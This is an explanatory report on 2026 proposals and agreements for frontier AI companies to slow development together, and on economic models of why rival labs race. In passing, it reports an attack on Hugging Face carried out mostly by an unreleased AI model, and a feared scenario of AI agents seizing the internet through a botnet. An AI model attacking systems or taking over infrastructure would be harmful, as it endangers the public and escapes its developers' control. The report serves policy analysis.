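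## Proposals and agreements to slow down together, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each acted alone and after an accident. Many of their employees wanted a way for all the leading companies to slow down together. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means limiting how fast capability advances so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August.

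The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do so (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request and describes it as preparation for future coordination.

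The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter is useful evidence about competition because so many insiders named competitive pressure as a concern and accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. But the signers were a small, self-selected share of the companies' staff. The request for tools also placed no burden on the companies, and people could sign it whether or not they supported slowing down.

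### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to start slowing down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

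Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is his judgement, not a measurement, and developers could also spend the time on products.

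His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded outside evaluators, as Anthropic had just promised to do.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

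Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

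### How his rivals responded

Three rivals backed Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

Altman was the most specific of the three. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. "Pacing will be well worth this cost", he wrote in a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements,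 including common tests, rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

None of the three said how much slower his company would go. Musk's record is a reason for caution, because he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then launched xAI that July. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

### Why the companies could not simply agree

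Competition law is one obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agree to delay better models, their customers have to wait longer for them. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court held that the statute does not let judges consider whether competition is good or bad.

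Shared safety tests carry much less legal risk than a joint limit on speed, because courts weigh the benefits of common standards against any harm to competition. This difference helps reconcile what Amodei and Altman said. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, while Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. A company can hire evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and most of the 2026 proposals called for government action.

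Companies would also have to check that their rivals were complying. Everyone can see a release, but a company can train a model in private or use one internally to speed up its research. Embedded evaluators could see this hidden work, which is why Amodei considers them essential to verifying any promise to slow down. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators and accept that some findings would stay confidential.

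An agreement would not restrain a company that had not signed it, even if every signatory complied. If the leading companies delayed their next models by three months, a company two months behind them that stayed out would finish a month ahead. Zuckerberg's opposition made this a practical problem within the United States, and Chinese companies pose the same problem abroad.

### The White House accord

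On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The same day, Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" the government's term for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

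The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
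2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The second layer addresses a weakness that the attack on Hugging Face exposed. A team responsible for following up on warnings might have stopped the evaluation before the attack.

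Auditors who check whether a company's controls work as intended could pass a company whose controls are weak by design. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so rivals may learn little about how careful the company is. A company that would slow down if it knew its rivals were being careful needs that information. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could provide some of it.

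The accord has no legal penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development, so Zuckerberg could sign without changing his position. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more capable and independent. The accord may have the most effect at companies such as Meta and xAI, which scored poorly in the 2026 safety index, if they do hire outside auditors.

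The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In early December the accord was still voluntary.

### Five principles for a law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for this wait with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

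How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose research goes *a* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In *T* days of waiting, a company using the old model does research that would have taken *T*/*a* days with the new one. The wait therefore sets the company back *T*(1 − 1/*a*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
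|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule would therefore slow companies only a little while AI contributed little to research, and would slow them most when AI was doing the most to speed up its own development. It would also need a clear definition of "much stronger". Otherwise a company could avoid waiting by building a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last.

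Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas, so that states can go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions and with Amodei's view that liability alone isn't enough.

### Whom the rules would protect

Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests, often by putting newcomers at a disadvantage. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's delay to its next model in November partly met his test. Axios reported in December in "AI leaders beg" that Sacks still called the November plan regulatory capture.

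The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because a compliance programme that costs $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion. The leaders would also keep their lead if every company had to slow down equally. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The companies already had reason to want predictable rules. Fortune reported that the administration had spent that summer restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency.

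Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit this explanation well. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits, and he opposes both. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, it would also hold back the leader while others caught up.

The rules might reduce the danger even if the motive was selfish, because in the 2013 race model, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk. But having fewer competitors could also raise prices and give the remaining companies more power, so lawmakers have reason to examine who each rule would hurt.

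### A ban instead of a speed limit

Other critics think pacing is much too weak. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to an article in Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The article's title describes the bill as criminalising AI already in use.

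Supporters of a ban can point out that a fixed wait ends on schedule whether or not researchers have solved alignment. If that takes ten years, a rule that adds a few months to each generation only postpones the disaster. Amodei's proposal to let officials block risky training partly addresses this, but only if they are willing to use that power and can recognise which training is too dangerous.

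Besides his concern about authoritarian states, Amodei objects that a pause would deprive people of great benefits. A ban would also be harder to sustain than a speed limit, because a state or company would gain more by breaking it. But inspectors might find it easier to enforce a complete ban on certain kinds of training than a rule that allows the training after a wait.

The two sides may be able to agree on restricting recursive self-improvement. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

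### The lead over China

Sacks and other critics in Silicon Valley argued that a slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China had similar doubts. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

Suppose a company under the waiting rule builds three much stronger models a year, and each doubles the speed of research. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each model would set the company back about 90 to 135 days a year. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, their lead would last between about 16 months and four years. This assumes that Chinese companies keep up their pace, although slower American progress would give them less to copy.

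Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, and agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also argues that a wider agreement to slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weakest on verification, because it is harder to measure research than to count missiles.

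### What Congress might do

US legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Neither Amodei's principles nor the proposed ban had become law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and were due to take control in January, and their leaders had joined the calls for a bill on AI risks.

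Trump could still veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

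## Models of when rival companies slow down, 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but thought companies would struggle to enforce a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Their economic model is one of several from that year that examine when rival companies slow down and what each needs to know about the others.

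### A race against a safety threshold

Twelve days after Amodei's September essay, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, presented a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. A company that races adds one unit of capability a year, and a company that pauses adds none. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster occurs at a hazard rate of λ a year and would permanently end both companies' profits.

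A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a year of racing raises a company's profit by 65 per cent when its rival makes no progress and by 22 per cent when its rival races too.

Suppose the companies are level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. They can race, or they can pace by advancing at speed *g* so that they never cross the threshold.

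- If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and there is no danger.
- If both race, their profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher interest rate would. The net rate is α − β − λ.

Pacing is better for both companies when *g*(α − β) > α − β − λ, or equivalently when λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the cutoff for λ is 0.1 a year, or about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing. Below that cutoff, both companies do better by racing, and neither would keep to a slower pace.

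The companies in the model accept this much danger because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

### Why a shared benefit may not be enough

Above the cutoff, both companies prefer pacing, and pacing is an equilibrium. For example, each company can pace until the other races, and then race forever. But racing may also be an equilibrium, because slowing down alone is much less attractive than slowing down together.

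The danger to both companies depends on the more capable one. If the companies are level and one slows while the other keeps racing, it loses profit and the danger stays the same. A company that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing, but only at a higher cost in profit. If the leader paces at the threshold while its rival races to catch up, its profit grows at *g*α − β. If it races, the net rate is α − β − λ. Pacing is therefore better only when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example. The rival's progress hurts the leader in both cases, whereas an agreement to slow down would also have slowed the rival.

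The next table shows what each path is worth, in years of current profit, to companies that are level with each other at the threshold and discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

The middle row is an assurance game, so two companies that would both gain by pacing may still race.

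Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.05 and 0.125, because keeping to the threshold sacrifices less growth. Work on alignment can therefore make restraint easier even before anyone uses its results in a product.

Restraint that was worthwhile at the start can stop being worthwhile if companies put it off. Companies already above the threshold have to pause while safety catches up, and they remain in danger during the pause. With a hazard of 0.15, two level companies would pause if safety needed less than about a year to catch up, but would do better to keep racing if it needed longer.

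### Models that rivals cannot see

So far each company has seen everything its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop new models in private and deploy them after a fixed lag. A company can then race in secret for the whole lag before its rival finds out, and by then the rival, racing at the same top speed, can never catch up.

With the profit rates above, their formula gives the longest lag at which an agreement to pace would hold.

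| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.11, both companies would prefer pacing to racing, but a lag of six months would be enough for each to cheat. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. With any lag, both companies may still race, however great the danger, because a company that slows down alone when the two are level doesn't make itself safer.

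This supports Amodei's case for embedded evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh give as one way for companies to reveal internal progress before deployment. But the model assumes that a system can't cause a disaster until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an AI model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so hidden work may become dangerous before deployment.

### When better information backfires

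In the 2013 race model, teams chose only once, and knowing more about capability often made them take more risks. In the 2026 models, companies can respond to what they learn, which sometimes makes them more cautious.

In *Racing to Ruin*, from July, a company that stops can never start again, unlike in the September model, so it cannot respond to a rival's progress by resuming development. The hazard comes only from further development and may rise as the technology advances. Even when each company sees at once that the other has stopped, competition makes them stop too late. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a steadily rising hazard, the two would do best to stop when the hazard reached 0.2 a year. In equilibrium the leader continues until it reaches 0.5, because a company deciding whether to go a little further compares the hazard with what it would gain if its rival stood still.

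A delay in learning that a rival has stopped makes this worse. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain to happen eventually.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is high, two companies that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so. At intermediate levels, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and somewhat faster detection can make stopping less likely. A company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting, so each waits for the other to go first. Very fast detection removes the problem, because a company that stops can then count on its rival to follow almost immediately. In this model, governments could therefore do harm by improving monitoring only slightly,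 which gives them a reason to monitor well rather than abandon monitoring.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a lab that has found a dangerous capability in its own system and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders fix weaknesses, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

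In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced labs that hold such evidence publish it, compared with 28 per cent of other labs, and each warning has a 61 per cent chance of making the rival accelerate. Ding then adds a confidential channel for warning defenders, which gives two-thirds as much protection as a public warning. Advanced labs now send some of their reports privately, and the proportion that report, publicly or privately, rises to 31 per cent. The chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate falls to 8 per cent, because the rival needs to accelerate less often to discourage advanced labs from publishing. The total reduction in the probability of an accident grows from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points.

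In the model, if the outside reward for publishing warnings is large enough, the rival accelerates after every warning, and the warnings raise the overall risk of an accident. Without a reward, a lab warns only if this makes an accident less likely, since it would otherwise do better to say nothing.

Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, which described both the model's dangers and its capabilities. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

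### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how much competition speeds up AI development and why. Its model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses 5 per cent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Greater capability raises the danger, and accumulated safety knowledge lowers it. A disaster at any lab ruins all three.

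When the three labs race, they devote 50 per cent of their computing power to capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of disaster. Gan compares this with a common rule that binds all three to the share that is best for them jointly. Under this rule, they devote 0.06 per cent, take 69 months, and face about a 6 per cent probability of disaster.

By the end of the 69 months, 0.06 per cent of a lab's computing power is more than its entire supply at the start, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and so grows nearly 2,900-fold. A milder rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would still leave a 47 per cent probability of disaster.

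The rule maximises the labs' own expected value. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a disaster would do to anyone else, so even the rule's pace may not be best for the public.

### Separating the prize from the shared risk

Gan's three labs go faster than they would under the rule because they compete for a commercial prize that only one can win, and because each ignores the harm a disaster would do to the other two. Gan separates the two effects by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it.

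- Under the common rule, a month of delay costs only the interest lost by waiting, which is 0.25 per cent of the labs' value. The month is worth it if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.
- A racing lab also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it another 2.5 per cent. The total is 2.75 per cent.
- If the lab causes a disaster, two-thirds of the industry's loss falls on its rivals. The lab counts only its own third, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or about 0.083.

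A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the rule does. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each influence.

| Competition for the prize | Share of the industry's loss each lab counts | Reduction in hazard needed | Research share | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One third | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | All | 0.028 | 3.1% | 33% |
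| No | One third | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 12% |
| No (common rule) | All | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the damage its own research might do, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

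The share of the gap attributed to each influence depends on the order in which they are considered, because their effects multiply. The prize adds 2.5 per cent to the loss from a month's delay, and ignoring two-thirds of the damage then triples the effect of that loss on the lab's decision. Neither influence alone would produce a research share near 50 per cent. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest, but neither order is the correct one.

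Gan also chose how strongly the market rewards being first, rather than measuring it. The model assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and Gan set the strength of the reward to produce that figure. At that strength, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5. If the true research share is lower, or if labs also race for reasons the model omits, such as a founder's ambition, the model overestimates how strongly the market rewards being first.

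### The 75 per cent is an assumption

The 75 per cent probability is an assumption of the scenario. Gan took it, along with the 18 months and the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows how rivals might behave if racing were that dangerous, but it provides no evidence that racing is that dangerous.

Gan therefore repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of disaster for racing labs. The common rule reduces that probability to 3.8 per cent, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of this gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average over both orders is 44 per cent, so by this measure the damage that labs ignore now matters more than the prize.

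If the probability is below about 12 per cent, impatience and ignored damage alone push the labs past a 50 per cent research share, so no strength of contest makes them choose that share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent for extremely bad outcomes. The surveys did not ask about a full-speed race through this period, for which Gan expects a higher figure. If the survey figures did apply to such a race, Gan's explanation of why labs race would not hold.

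### Safety budgets, pledges and open publication

Gan used the 75 per cent scenario to test several policies. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of disaster would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited capability research. If labs learned 25 per cent more from their safety research, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the same speed, but the labs would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 per cent.

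These reactions are probably too strong, because the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers. A real company that moved all its computers to research would soon run short of money.

Restraint by one lab reduces the probability of disaster by roughly a quarter as much as the same restraint binding every lab. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If the rivals had not responded, it would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, so the careful lab's influence on them accounts for only four percentage points of the reduction. That is a modest result for the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for, although Gan leaves out recruitment, shared safety methods and pressure on governments, through which Amodei expects most of the influence to work. Gan also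 finds that if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a company's value, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

A promise by all three labs to follow the common pace would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it. In the model, the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race either. Audits might still make the labs safer at a given speed, for instance by making them do more safety research, but Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

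Open publication has a much larger effect. If all three labs published their capability findings immediately, they would always be equally advanced, so none could win the prize by getting ahead. Extra research by one lab would make every lab arrive sooner and raise everyone's risk in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner. In this ideal case, the labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

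In Gan's ideal case, rivals receive every advance immediately, so no lab can win the prize by cutting safety. Bostrom, by contrast, feared in 2016 that openness would make a race more dangerous. Any delay in publishing weakens Gan's result, since a lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead and some of the reason to race. Labs could also keep their best work private, and publication would help foreign rivals, which the model omits. A company that had to pay for its research might also prefer to let the others do it.

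### How many companies

In Gan's main version, two racing labs use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 per cent, and four use all that the model allows. The probability of disaster rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. Each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from, and it reduces the share of the damage that each lab takes into account. If every new lab also adds a fixed danger of its own, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

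*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for an industry in which companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that a disaster caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

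The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when few companies are racing, because each company can do more safety work, but they make it more dangerous when many are. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few companies, much as Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power sometimes makes a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation or a cautious public project can sometimes help.

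Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, rivals each decide how tightly to restrict a technology, and the least restricted version determines the danger to everyone. A single developer is the safest case and two rivals are the most dangerous, but adding further rivals makes them more careful. With many rivals, a company that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, but it still faces all of the added danger.

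Polborn's result that two rivals are the worst case holds, by the paper's own formula, only if the most reckless player would lose more from a disaster than it would gain from winning. If it would gain more from winning, three rivals are more dangerous than two. The second case is likely for a company that thinks of disaster as bankruptcy, and less likely for one that thinks of it as human extinction.

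### Which assumptions reverse the results

In all these models, restraint by several companies is more effective than restraint by one, but the models differ on how rivals react to the first company that slows down. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, labs may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same slowdown can lead to lasting safety or merely eliminate the leader's advantage, depending on what the rival intends to do once it catches up.

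Companies' ability to respond to each other later may matter as much as the danger of the race. The hazard during Gan's race averages about 0.9 a year. In the September model, with the profit rates used above, racing is no longer an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds 0.25. At a hazard of 0.9, racing would be an equilibrium only if a year of progress multiplied a company's profit by more than six while its rival stood still. Gan's labs race despite the higher hazard, partly because each chooses one research share for the whole period and so cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for racing. Real companies can do both if they can see what their rivals are doing.

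Whether rivals slow down also depends on the value of coming second. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loser of a race to AGI loses its sovereignty, and the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. In the September model, the company that is behind still earns a profit, so both companies have something to protect. AI would be more like the September model if customers could easily switch to a later product, and more like *Strategic Preemption* if a system let its owner disable everyone else's.

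Competition can even make companies deploy AI too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experience. Waiting to learn from others works only if the early failures are survivable. They also find that premature deployment is more likely when companies' technologies are more similar.

The companies also have to judge the danger correctly. If the hazard in the September model were 0.15 but both companies thought it was 0.05, they would race, even with perfect information about each other's progress. They would also race if the hazard really were 0.05, because both would profit from racing, although people who owned no shares in either company would face the same yearly risk of disaster. Better monitoring and greater trust wouldn't change that decision, and only an outside rule or penalty could.
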